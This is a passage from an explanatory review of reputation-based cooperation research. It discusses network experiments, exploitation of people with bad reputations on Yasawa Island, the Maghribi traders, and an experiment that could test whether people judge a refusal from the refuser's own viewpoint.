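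*The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* pools data from nine experiments with networks of at least ten people to study inequality. Each experiment varied how much participants knew about other people's past actions. The analysis includes only experiments that gave people accurate, objective information, so it leaves out gossip and subjective ratings, the main ways private opinions spread outside the laboratory.

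### What happens when a community looks the other way?

Evidence from Fiji suggests that communities can excuse people for harming someone with a bad reputation, as well as for refusing to help them. In *How Exploitation Launched Human Cooperation*, Bhui, Chudek and Henrich describe villagers on Yasawa Island who regularly clean the village, construct communal buildings and prepare feasts together. In experiments these villagers share fairly equally, but unlike Western participants they generally won't pay to punish anyone.

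Interviews and vignette studies indicate that when one of the villagers consistently fails to contribute, which is rare, gossip first damages that person's reputation. Someone, often with an old grudge, may then steal the person's crops. The community would normally investigate a theft, but it overlooks this one because the victim has a bad reputation.

This arrangement resembles Simple Standing, with harm in place of refusal. Unlike costly punishment, it doesn't require persuading anyone to punish at a loss, because the thief gains from punishing. But it lets people with grudges harm anyone whose reputation has fallen, including someone who lost it through a mistake.

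Bhui and colleagues also question whether people judge refusals in the way most models assume. To blame someone for not helping, people must notice that help wasn't given and agree on who should have given it, whereas a theft is easier to see. They cite psychological evidence that people condemn harmful acts more severely than equally intentional failures to act.

They therefore built a model in which doing nothing can damage a reputation only if observers mistake it for theft, as they sometimes do. People lose a good reputation by exploiting someone in good standing and can regain it by contributing to the community. Those in bad standing can be exploited without penalty, and this threat can keep people cooperating, especially when victims lose much more than thieves gain.

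Bolton and colleagues cite a historical example of a similar rule in trade, from a 1989 study by Greif of the Maghribi traders. These eleventh-century Mediterranean merchants wrote to one another about the honesty of their overseas agents and agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated any of them. If that agent later traded as a merchant, other agents could cheat him without being branded as cheats themselves.

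These cases show that communities can recognise justified defection outside the laboratory. But villagers gossip and merchants wrote letters, so both communities could bring their opinions together before acting on them. Neither case shows what would have happened if people had disagreed about who deserved to be refused cooperation.

### Why may these results not apply to private opinions?

In the laboratory games, researchers give each donor an accurate record of the recipient, and any other donor in the same position would see the same record. Donors judge the recipient for themselves, but these records remove most of the errors that start disagreements in the models.

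The surveys leave even less room for disagreement. The night-shift story says that all the colleagues, "including you", like or dislike the recipient, so participants can't have a different opinion of the recipient from the donor's. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 don't seem to have filled this gap, and Yamamoto and colleagues leave fully private assessment to future work.

People with the same information can still disagree if they judge by different rules. Suppose Ann has refused Dan, who always refuses others. A donor who only counts Ann's refusals thinks worse of her, while one who looks up the reason excuses her. Swakman and colleagues found both kinds of donor in the same experiment, but *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) notes that standard models assume everyone follows the same norm. So real people could disagree even without the errors that start disagreement in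 most of the models.

None of these experiments directly tests whether people judge a donor from the donor's own viewpoint. Swakman and colleagues came close, because donors who looked up a refusal saw exactly what the refuser had seen. But these donors knew nothing else about the person refused, so empathetic and egocentric judgement would have led them to the same verdict.

To separate the two, researchers could tell Ann that Dan had refused others and tell Ben that Dan had helped them. Ann would then refuse to help Dan, and Ben would learn what she had been told. If Ben still thought well of Dan but excused Ann, he would be judging her from her own viewpoint. If he condemned her, the researchers could continue the game and measure whether the disagreement about Dan led to disagreements about other people, as it does in the models.
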